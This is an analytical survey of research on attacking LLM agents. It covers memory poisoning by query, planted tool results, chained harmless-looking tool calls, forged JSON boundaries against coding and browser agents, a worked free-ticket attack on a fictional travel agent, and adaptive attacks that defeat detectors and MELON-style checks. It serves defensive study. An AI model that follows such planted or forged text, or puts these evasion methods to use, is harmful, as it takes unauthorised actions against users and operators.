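In many products, a *reranker*, often another language model, compares the search results with the question more carefully before the answering model sees them. Chang and colleagues didn't test their attack against a reranker.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested seven other attacks on a shopping assistant with a reranker. The software retrieved ten products, and the reranker passed five of them to the model, which recommended three. The attacker edited the description of a product that normally ranked tenth to try to get it recommended. Yin and colleagues compared the full system with a version in which the edited product was always among the ten results.

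| How the attack text was written | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed instruction for every product | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| By a language model, three methods | 49.5% to 56.8% | 40.3% to 53.5% |
| By gradient methods, three methods | 1.3% to 2.3% | 0.8% to 2.0% |

The fixed instruction lost most of its success because it diluted the product description, so the search often stopped returning the product. The three methods that used a language model kept more of the relevant wording. One even did better in the full system because its text repeated the shopper's query several times, so the search ranked it higher.

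Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the danger by skipping retrieval. That is consistent with their results for the fixed instruction, but the gradient methods barely worked even when retrieval was guaranteed, so the search step explains little of their failure. All the results come from product search and one small model, Qwen3-8B, which served as both reranker and recommender. They don't show whether Chang and colleagues' prefixes would get past a reranker, which might rank the text low because it doesn't answer the query.

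### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

An attacker may not need to add a document at all if the agent saves its own conversations. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, present an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user makes the agent write the harmful records itself. One of the targets is a hospital agent that reuses saved questions as examples, as the agents in the MEXTRA tests did. The attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

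1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a false claim that A's data is now stored under B's number.
2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and looks up B. The software saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with less and less of the claim. The search returns the earlier records, and the agent follows their example.
4. Eventually the attacker can leave out the claim. The memory now contains ordinary questions about A, each with reasoning that leads to B.

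When a doctor later asks about patient A, the search finds these records because the questions look alike. Gradually shortening the false claim makes the records easier to find, since a question with a long claim attached would look less like the doctor's.

Dong and colleagues tested hospital, shopping and question-answering agents that ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They sent 10 or 15 attack questions per target, mixed with ordinary questions from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions produced the intended reasoning, and the agents used it to answer 76.8% of the victims' later questions. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% when it swapped products on an agent running GPT-4o.

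The attack needs several things to be true at once:

- The attacker and the victim share a memory. Separate memories block this route unless the attacker can get into the victim's account.
- The software saves the attacker's conversations. The shopping agent kept only those that the user marked as successful, but an attacker can approve their own.
- The attacker knows a name or number that the victim will mention.
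- Few honest records resemble the victim's question more closely than the planted ones do.

The last condition can determine whether the attack succeeds. The patient swap succeeded 68.9% of the time with 25 ordinary questions mixed in, but only 31.1% with 100. The product swap's success rate hardly changed, going from 98.9% to 97.8%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are short and similarly worded, so legitimate records about other patients compete with the planted ones to be retrieved.

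Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a steeper drop. They repeated the patient swap with 50 wordings of the false claim. When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. Those rates fell to about 7% and 0%, respectively, when the memory started with six correct records, two of them about the victim.

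This attack was weaker than the original because it used two attack questions instead of 15 and covered only one pair of patients. Using four attack questions made little difference. Retrieving ten records instead of three raised success to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama. With six original records and four planted ones, the search was returning roughly the whole memory. The correct examples apparently still steered the model most of the time.

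Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital with millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the number of closely matching records matters more than the total. A patient whom nobody has asked about before would have few correct records that the agent could retrieve instead of the planted ones.

*InjecMEM* (2026) describes a variant that needs a single interaction and targets questions on a whole topic instead of one name.

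### One poisoned tool result

An outsider can also poison a private memory by getting its owner's agent to read planted text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes how an agent may save corrupted tool output during normal work. For example, the shop's agent might read a courier's note containing the claim that a manager has approved all refunds to a certain account, then save this as a fact for later sessions.

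Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (*MemoryDojo*, 2026) followed such text through five memory systems. They added it to one tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna (2026). They ran each test with simple attack texts and with texts that another model had improved through practice runs. The first four columns of figures are for the improved texts.

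| Memory system | Saved in memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Same, simple texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 30.4% | 9.3% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 64.1% | 46.3% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 29.3% | 21.0% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 32.1% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

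The fourth column of figures is the product of the two before it, as in the formula for the two conditions. Graphiti saved the text every time but was the least affected, mainly because its search returns short facts instead of full records. In one banking run, the saved record contained the whole attack text, but none of the retrieved facts did.

Practice mostly made the agent more likely to follow planted text once it had retrieved it. In Letta, retrieval rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, while the share of retrievals that the agent followed rose from 23.6% to 64.1%. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) similarly found that agents saved the malicious memory in all 2,520 attack runs but varied in whether they later leaked data.

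The attack text can also spread without the attacker's help. An agent that follows it may save a note about what it did, and that note can carry the instruction into later sessions. With the improved texts, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained attack text included a copy written after the first session.

Existing memories weakened this attack too. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations, the attack affected no later tasks in Letta and 1.5% to 5.3% in the other four systems. These tests also mixed tasks from all four areas, which lowered the attack's success rate even without the extra conversations. A low rate per task can still add up over time, and 45% of runs with Memora had at least one affected task.

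### Practising away from the target

An attacker can learn different things at each stage, depending on whether they use the agent themselves or only plant text for it to read.

| Stage | What a malicious user sees | What an outsider sees | What practice can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text enters the collection or memory | Sometimes a confirmation, such as a published review | The page or email they sent, but not whether the software stored it | What a copy of the memory software saves |
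| The search returns it | A reply that quotes or uses it | Usually nothing | The similarity score, or the rank if a search tool is public |
| The model acts on it | The reply in their own session | An action that reaches them, such as an email | How a copy of the agent responds |

In MINJA, the attacker can tell from the agent's reply whether the agent looked up the wrong patient, and can use this to decide how much of the false claim to remove. The attacker cannot see the victim's session.

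Practice matters more to an outsider who can't see the shop's documents. With access to the same embedding model, the attacker can measure exactly how similar the planted text is to an expected question, but they don't know what score it needs, because that depends on the other documents. If the shop's website has a public search box that uses the same documents and ranking, the attacker can see where the text ranks and revise it. A search box that matches keywords would be less useful for this.

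The attacker also has to guess the victim's wording. Small differences may not matter much, since rewording the questions reduced Chang and colleagues' retrieval rate by less than 10% on most collections. Guessing the wrong embedding model can matter far more. Prefixes made with the other seven models reached the top five results with OpenAI's model only 0% to 30% of the time. Prefixes made with OpenAI's model did much better on the other models, averaging 74% across all eight. The percentages before averaging are all multiples of ten, which suggests that each comes from only about ten questions.

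Practicing on a copy of the agent can help an attacker meet the second condition. All five memory systems in MemoryDojo are open source, so an attacker can run them privately. The texts that Yang and colleagues improved with GPT-5.6 Luna also affected agents running on three other models, so the copy doesn't need to match the target exactly.

None of this practice appears in the shop's logs, so an operator who watches for repeated failures, as David C advises, may see only the finished text.

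## How are harmless-looking tool calls combined into a harmful result?

An operator who checks every tool call before it runs can still miss an attack, because sometimes each call is a routine customer request and the harm comes from the order of the calls.

In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything, and finally to clear out old ZIP files.

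| Call | Original document | ZIP copy |
|---|---|---|
| Compress the document | Exists | Exists |
| Delete the original | Gone | Exists |
| Delete all ZIP files | Gone | Gone |

Deleting ZIP files is routine housekeeping while the original exists, but here it destroys the last copy. If $s_i$ is the state of the files after call $a_i$, and $T$ describes what a call does, then

$$s_i=T(s_{i-1},a_i)$$

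A check that examines only $a_3$ gives the same result whatever $s_2$ is, so it must either block every bulk deletion of ZIP files or allow this one. To distinguish harmful deletions from harmless ones, it also needs the current state or the earlier calls.

The shop has the same problem. Customers may ask the agent to change the email address on an account, or to send a refund as a gift card to the address on file. An attacker who changes the address on a stranger's account and then requests a refund receives the stranger's gift card.

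### How STAC builds a chain

The attacker in STAC, short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, is a malicious user. They know which tools the agent has and what data it can reach, but cannot see its system prompt or the model's weights. Language models prepare and run each attack:

1. A planning model designs a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last may look harmful.
2. A checking model runs each call in the environment. If a call fails, it changes the arguments or chooses another tool.
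3. A writing model works backwards from the calls. For each one except the last, it writes an innocent user message that would lead to it.
4. An attacking model talks to the agent and tries to obtain the last call. It has up to three turns and revises its message after each reply.

The software presents the messages from step 3 to the agent being tested as a finished conversation, complete with tool calls and results, rather than sending them live. The agent therefore starts with a record of having already cooperated. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could fabricate such a history through a hijacked account or software that accepts earlier messages from the client. An ordinary customer in a chat window would have to get the agent to take every step.

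The 483 test cases come from four complex simulated environments, such as a bank and an office, and 62 simpler ones.

| Model | Success on the first turn | Success within three turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 94.0% |
| Mistral Large | 82.8% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Small | 80.7% | 91.3% |
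| Magistral Small | 46.2% | 77.8% |

The average within three turns is 91.2%. Magistral Small rarely refused, and its rate was lower mostly because it failed to carry out some calls correctly.

Much of this success doesn't depend on the chain. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also asked for the harmful result in a single message with no earlier conversation, and that worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The 22-point difference is a better measure of what chaining adds, although the full attack also had more turns in which to succeed. The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4.1 planned the attacks, judged whether they had worked and was one of the targets.

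Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker knew less. Li and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4.1 with a real file system and web browser, connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools. The attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover the data by using the tools. On 32 tasks, attacks with a prepared chain succeeded 35.5% of the time and improvised attacks 12.5%, a difference of only about seven tasks. Still, 35.5% is probably a better guide than 91.2% to what an attacker without inside knowledge could do.

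### An attacker who knows the defence

Li and colleagues then added five defences to GPT-4.1's system prompt. For four of them, they also gave the attacking model the exact wording and told it to get around the defence.

| Defence | What the agent gets | First turn | Within three turns | Within three turns, attacker told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.4% | 93.4% | |
| Spotlighting | Special characters that mark the user's text | 85.3% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
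| Failure modes | A list of ten kinds of mistake to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% | 83.2% |
| Summarisation | An order to sum up the user's intent over the whole conversation | 79.3% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Reasoning | An order to weigh harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| ToolShield | Guidelines learned from earlier attacks in the same environments | 68.5% | 78.1% | not tested |

Weighing harms and benefits stopped many first attempts, but the attacker recovered most of its lost success rate in two more turns. ToolShield held up better, though it had the advantage of examples from the test environments. On three other models, attacks succeeded 74.3% to 92.5% of the time against the four defences that don't learn from examples.

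The attacker did 7 to 10 points worse when it knew the defence. Li and colleagues compared the transcripts and found that it had used hypothetical or academic excuses instead of letting the conversation lead naturally to the last call. These excuses gave the agent new reasons to refuse.

The result has more to do with this attacker, which followed an order to bypass the defence even though its usual approach worked better. An attacker who knows the defence's wording can still choose the attack that ignores it, so the result is not a reason for operators to publish their defences, and the higher figure in each row remains the one to plan for.

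### Five kinds of long attack

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested tool chaining and four other attacks that take several steps. The benchmark has 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. A malicious user carries out tool chaining and intent hijacking, while an outsider carries out the other three by planting text.

- **Intent hijacking:** The user builds up a plausible story. In one example, a supposed internal auditor begins with questions about suppliers' emails and ends with a rule that deletes messages from every mailbox in the organisation.
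- **Tool chaining:** The user leads the agent through a chain like those in STAC. The attacker also revises its messages when it stops making progress.
- **Objective drifting:** Planted text on web pages shifts the agent's priorities. A shopping agent with orders to keep costs down bought a T-shirt for $49.99, although without the planted text it chose one for $13.71.
- **Task injection:** Text in several tool results adds a harmful task to the user's own.
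- **Memory poisoning:** The agent saves planted text as a user preference and acts on it later.

The table shows attack success rates, rounded to whole percentages. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 48% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 | 53% | 90% | 67% | 87% | 35% | 66% |
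| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 79% | 80% | 63% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60% | 95% | 74% | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46% | 96% | 16% | 43% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27% | 73% | 5% | 0% | 39% | 29% |

The paper lists an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the mean of the model's five results is 60.2%. For each of the other five models, the overall rate matches the mean of its results.

Tool chaining was the most successful attack on every model. The difference between attacks was largest for Claude, which mostly resisted persuasion, while tool chaining succeeded 73% of the time. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to safeguards that respond to an openly harmful task but miss one split into harmless calls.

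That explanation doesn't fit their own example of a chain very well. In one of its four steps, the user asks the agent to add an appendix to a holiday itinerary and supplies text containing instructions for building a bomb. Checking this call alone could have caught the attack.

### Several planted texts instead of one

In task injection, the attacker tries to make a harmful call follow naturally from the user's task. Suppose the user asks the agent to add an event to a calendar, and the attacker wants the agent to send an email. An order to send the email would look out of place in a calendar entry, so the attacker plants a reason to search the mailbox, which seems relevant to the event. The search then finds a second planted text that gives the agent a reason to send the email.

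Jiang and colleagues compared this with a single planted message that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first.

| Model | Single message | Staged texts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All of these percentages fit a test with 144 cases, in which successful attacks on GPT-5.1 would have risen from three to 31. No successful attacks on Claude in 144 cases would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

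The tenfold rise against GPT-5.1 can't be credited to staging alone, because the staged attack had other advantages. The single message was a fixed template, whereas the staged attacker could run the agent, read its tool calls and private reasoning, and write new texts up to five times. It could also copy ideas from attacks that had already worked. The printed example also imitates the markers that separate messages in the model's input. A fairer test would give the single-message attacker the same feedback.

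Jiang and colleagues also tested two of the attacks on GPT-4o and Qwen-3 with different numbers of turns and rewriting steps. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% to about 80% at five turns, while against Qwen-3 it levelled off near 90% by the third turn. Additional rewriting steps produced smaller and more gradual gains. They conclude that the number of turns matters more than the amount of rewriting.

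The comparison is somewhat biased towards turns, however. An attack can still use its first draft without rewriting, but it can't succeed without any turns. If the attacker's plan needs four stages, cutting it to two also removes the harmful call.

### Four defences against long attacks

Jiang and colleagues tested two defences against the malicious user: a safety reminder in the system prompt, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Against planted text, they tried repeating the user's request at every step, and using a small DeBERTa model to look for instructions in tool results. These are the average success rates across the six models, calculated from their results.

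| Attack | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard | Repeated request | DeBERTa detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% | | |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% | | |
| Objective drifting | 56% | | | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | | | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | | | 32% | 38% |

No defence worked well on everything, but the detector did better against task injection than the paper's pessimistic conclusion suggests. Jiang and colleagues don't say whether the attacker could revise its texts to get past the detector. They measured only the success rate and the number of turns, not how often the detector would block harmless text.

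Llama Guard barely affected intent hijacking but stopped many of the tool chains. If every message in a chain were harmless, a message classifier should have flagged very little. Many chains probably contained at least one visibly harmful message, like the one with the appendix, so the 73% to 96% success rates for tool chaining overstate how often the harm is hidden in the sequence.

### Choosing a tool that fits the task

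An outsider who can plant only one text can still make the resulting call look less suspicious by choosing a tool that fits the user's task. In *AdapTools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning of models that had rejected planted instructions and found that some did so because the requested tool had nothing to do with the user's task. If an agent is reading café reviews to order a user's coffee, for example, a planted request to transfer money looks more plausible than one to delete files.

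Their method predicts what the agent would normally do next and then looks for a harmful tool that resembles it. From ordinary runs, the attacker counts how often tool $j$ follows tool $i$:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{\text{count}(i\rightarrow j)}{\sum_k \text{count}(i\rightarrow k)}$$

Suppose agents that have just read reviews go on to place an order in 70 of 100 runs and to look up a route in the other 30. The attacker predicts an order. With $f^*$ for that predicted tool and $\phi$ for an embedding model, the attacker chooses the harmful tool

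$$f_a=\arg\max_f\ \cos\big(\phi(f),\phi(f^*)\big)$$

which in this case might be the money transfer. The attacker has to know which tool the agent used last, so Wang and colleagues assume someone who runs an MCP server that the agent calls.

Wang and colleagues tested AdapTools on a new collection of 3,691 ordinary agent runs and 277 tools that could do damage. An attacking model also read why the agent had refused and reworded its instructions, up to five times. The attack succeeded 26.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 20.3% on DeepSeek-R1 and 35.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. AutoHijacker, the best of four older attacks, succeeded 12.0%, 9.3% and 22.4% of the time on the same models, although Wang and colleagues had to rebuild it because its code isn't public. On three small open models, AdapTools succeeded 44.4% to 69.3% of the time.

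Choosing a fitting tool accounted for the smaller part of this gain, raising success from 21.4% to 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and from 52.7% to 60.6% on Qwen3-8B. Better wording probably explains most of the rest.

The better disguise also has a drawback for the attacker. An attack counts as a success if the agent calls the chosen tool, but that may not be the tool the attacker wanted. For example, an agent's willingness to transfer money doesn't help an attacker who wants a particular file.

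### Forging facts instead of giving orders

The outside attackers described so far all need the agent to accept a new task or priority. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on forged facts.

They divide what an agent reads into trusted data $D_T$, which a tool generates, and untrusted data $D_U$, which a stranger can write. The sender's address on an email is trusted, and the body is untrusted. The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part, and the attack works if the model behaves as though that text were in the trusted part:

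$$\mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\;D_U\Vert D_A)\big)\approx \mathrm{LLM}\big(I,(D_T\Vert D_A,\;D_U)\big)$$

The instructions $I$ are the same on both sides, so a filter that looks for smuggled orders has nothing to find.

The forgery exploits punctuation. Software usually passes tool results to the model in a format such as JSON, where quotation marks and braces separate the sender from the body. The attacker types similar characters into the body of an email, followed by an invented second email from a trusted colleague. Ordinary software labels the typed quotation marks as plain text, so it doesn't mistake them for real boundaries, but a language model often does. The attack can work even with the wrong characters. With dollar signs in place of quotation marks, GPT-5.2 accepted the forged data in 38.8% of cases, compared with 41.8% for the standard version of the attack.

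Choi and colleagues demonstrated three forgeries on real products:

- **A button's number:** A product review includes a fake "Read More" button with the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser all clicked the wrong button. They number the parts of a page in order, so the attacker could predict the number.
- **An author's name:** On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a comment contains a second, forged comment from the project's maintainer. When the user asked for the maintainer's fix, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI ran the attacker's command.
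- **A past tool result:** The description of a proposed code change contains a forged record of a tool call that fetched the code, with harmless code as its result. The same three coding agents reviewed the harmless code and then merged the real, malicious code without looking at it.

With the forged tool result, a necessary call is missing, whereas in a STAC chain every call really happens and the harm comes from their combination. The software that runs the tools can detect that nobody fetched the code, so it could refuse to merge anything without a recorded review.

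Human approval helped little. The coding agents asked before they ran a command or merged the code, but they justified their requests with the forged facts. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but didn't say which button.

The attacker has to know the format in which the agent receives its data. They can read it directly if the tool is open source or runs on their own computer. Some formats exist only on the AI company's servers, but Choi told The Hacker News (2026) that his team had recovered those by jailbreaking the models over several turns, much as others recover system prompts. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, and that his team had heard of no fix. There were no public reports of anyone using it in a real attack.

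Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the forgery succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON data and 33.3% to 100% with web pages. Judging by the percentages, the web page tests probably used only about 15 cases per model.

Choi and colleagues then tested whole agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks on GPT-5.2, while forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. The ordinary instructions were older ones that came with the benchmark, so a modern attacker might do better than 0.2%. They repeated the test with several defences.

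| Defence | Success of forged data |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, which looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which makes a plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, with a separate model to read untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Progent, which applies permission rules to tool calls | 22.2% |
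| CaMeL Strict, which also tracks where data came from | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 attacks. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of them to a human but gave the right reason for only one, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

With the random codes, the software might rename "sender" to "sender_f7x9k2" for one session, and the agent ignores a forged sender without that code. This worked unless the agent processed a whole list, for example by adding up transactions that included a fake one. The agent still completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without a defence. CaMeL Strict stopped every attack, but its agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. OpenAI's Atlas browser resisted the button attack because it gives page elements random numbers.

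### A free flight, step by step

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) combines several of these techniques into one attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent that searches for flights, takes payment and issues tickets. The example shows how each piece of information leads to the next, but it is constructed and has no success rate, so it can't show how often a real agent would fail. Amit works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, and the article promotes that product.

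The attacker wants a ticket without paying for it:

1. **Learn the rules.** The attacker asks what has to happen before a booking and makes a few borderline requests. The replies reveal that Varda won't issue a ticket without a successful payment on record.
2. **Map the tools.** Questions and error messages reveal the names of the flight, payment and email tools. The booking tool requires an offer number and a transaction number.
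3. **Study a real payment.** The attacker makes one genuine booking and asks Varda to show the payment tool's output, which reveals the exact format.
4. **Get a live offer.** The attacker searches for a flight at $602.24 and asks for its offer number, which the website hides but Varda doesn't treat as secret. The number soon expires, so the rest has to happen in the same session.
5. **Forge the history.** In the chat, the attacker enters a fake payment result for $602.24 with an invented transaction number, followed by a fake reply in which Varda accepts the payment.
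6. **Skip the payment.** The attacker asks for the ticket. Varda finds the supposed payment in the conversation and calls the booking tool. The flight server accepts the transaction number because it has the right format, and confirms the booking.

A different check would break each step:

| Step | Check that would break it |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules | The booking server enforces the payment rule, so knowing the rule is no help |
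| Map the tools | Software removes tool names and arguments from replies and error messages |
| Study a real payment | Customers get a receipt, never the tool's raw output |
| Get a live offer | The server keeps the offer number and links the customer's choice to it |
| Forge the history | Software confirms payments from its own log of tool calls, not from the conversation |
| Skip the payment | The flight server looks up the transaction in the payments database |

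Amit recommends the database lookup, along with human confirmation for valuable actions and monitoring for the earlier steps. The checks on tool names, receipts and offer numbers would mainly slow the attacker down, since the attacker may have other ways to learn the same things. The lookup protects the money even if the attacker knows everything and Varda accepts the entire forged history.

But confirming that the transaction exists isn't enough, because after step 3 the attacker has a real transaction number from the genuine booking and could reuse it for another flight. The server also needs to check that the payment came from this customer, matches this offer and price, and hasn't already been used to buy a ticket.

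## Do filters and training stop an attacker who adapts?

A lookup in the payments database can expose an invented payment, but no lookup can determine whether a sentence in a product review is a complaint or an attempt to redirect the agent. Companies therefore also try to train the model to resist hostile text, or to filter that text out just before the model reads it.

### Four kinds of defence

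*Prompt-based defences* change how the software presents text to the model. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from text that a stranger may have written. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads. The paragraph about late addenda that Jain and colleagues tested is also a prompt-based defence. All of these defences rely on the model's tendency to follow instructions, which the attacker also exploits.

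*Trained defences* change the model's weights. Developers collect examples of injected instructions, pair each one with a response that ignores it, and train the model on the pairs. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way.

*Detectors* are separate classifiers, often much smaller than the agent's own model. They score text before the agent reads it or replies before they are sent, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses.

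*Hidden checks* rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text under inspection. If the word is missing from the answer, the model has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with one to summarise the tool results. For example, an order record might contain a hidden instruction to refund a stranger. If the agent still attempts that refund in the second run, without the user's request, the record must have caused it.

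### Eight defences for agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences, tailoring each attack to the defence. They tested two small agents, based on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 100 cases in which a tool result contained a harmful instruction. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, including the weights. Using the gradient method, the attacker placed a string of tokens next to the instruction and changed the string, keeping changes that made the harmful tool call more likely.

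Against a detector, the string also has to make the tool result look harmless. The attacker therefore minimises a weighted sum:

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, $L_{\text{detect}}$ is low when the detector is likely to pass the text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. A detector trained on known injections caught 61% of the plain instructions. After this optimisation, it caught 1% of the instructions aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

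Every defence failed in more than half of cases. With no defence, the plain instructions had succeeded 56% of the time against the Vicuna agent and 9% against the Llama agent, so the adapted attacks did better against most defended agents than the plain ones had against undefended agents.

Part of that gain comes from adding an optimised string, regardless of the defence. To separate this from the effect of tailoring the string to the defence, Zhan and colleagues compared a string made for the undefended agent with one made for the defence. They did this for two defences designed to stop such strings. One blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and the other rewords outside text before the agent reads it.

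| Defence | Agent | String made for no defence | String made for this defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable text blocked | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Improbable text blocked | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Outside text reworded | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Outside text reworded | Llama | 8% | 54% |

Tailoring the attack to the defence made a large difference in every row. But few outsiders have a product's weights, both models are old and small, and Zhan and colleagues did not test combinations of defences. They also designed their strings to influence only the agent's next action. In thefts that needed one tool call to read data and another to send it, the strings did little to help the second call succeed.

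### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Most of the tests by Nasr and colleagues did not require access to the model's weights. For each of twelve defences, they chose the methods they expected to work best from the four kinds of attack in their loop.

They used reinforcement learning to attack four of the defences. Against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, it succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 96% for the gradient method. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which use training to defend against jailbreaks and injection respectively. In the DataSentinel test, the attacker had to make a model switch from judging the mood of a text to looking for spam, or the reverse. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, and DataSentinel never flagged the attack.

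The other eight defences faced the search attack and the human competitors in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. The search attack had up to 800 tries at each of 80 cases. The table compares it with a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median number of tries covers only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median tries | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
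|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

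Nasr and colleagues describe attack success against the two prompt-based defences as rising from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, so an adaptive attacker had little protection to break.

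Meta SecAlign's developers report that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The training did slow the attacker down, raising the median number of tries from 14 for the ordinary Llama model to 37. Adding PIGuard to Meta SecAlign lowered the search attack's success rate to 64% and raised the median to 93 tries, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 73% to 38%.

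Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. Such texts are also hard for detectors to catch because they read like routine office notes.

Attackers succeed more often against MELON when they know how it works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge, because some texts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the real run. When Nasr and colleagues described MELON to the attacking model, it wrote instructions to take the harmful action during the user's task but do something harmless during a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

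GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks better than the other models. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence, and PIGuard and Spotlighting each cut the search attack's success rate by more than a third. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would break it too, but they did not test this.

### People against the search program

The competition and the search attack had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while the people in the competition collectively succeeded in all 29.

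This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each task and the search program ran only once. Comparing the program with individuals is fairer. Of the three competitors who attempted all 29 tasks, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search program beat the other two.

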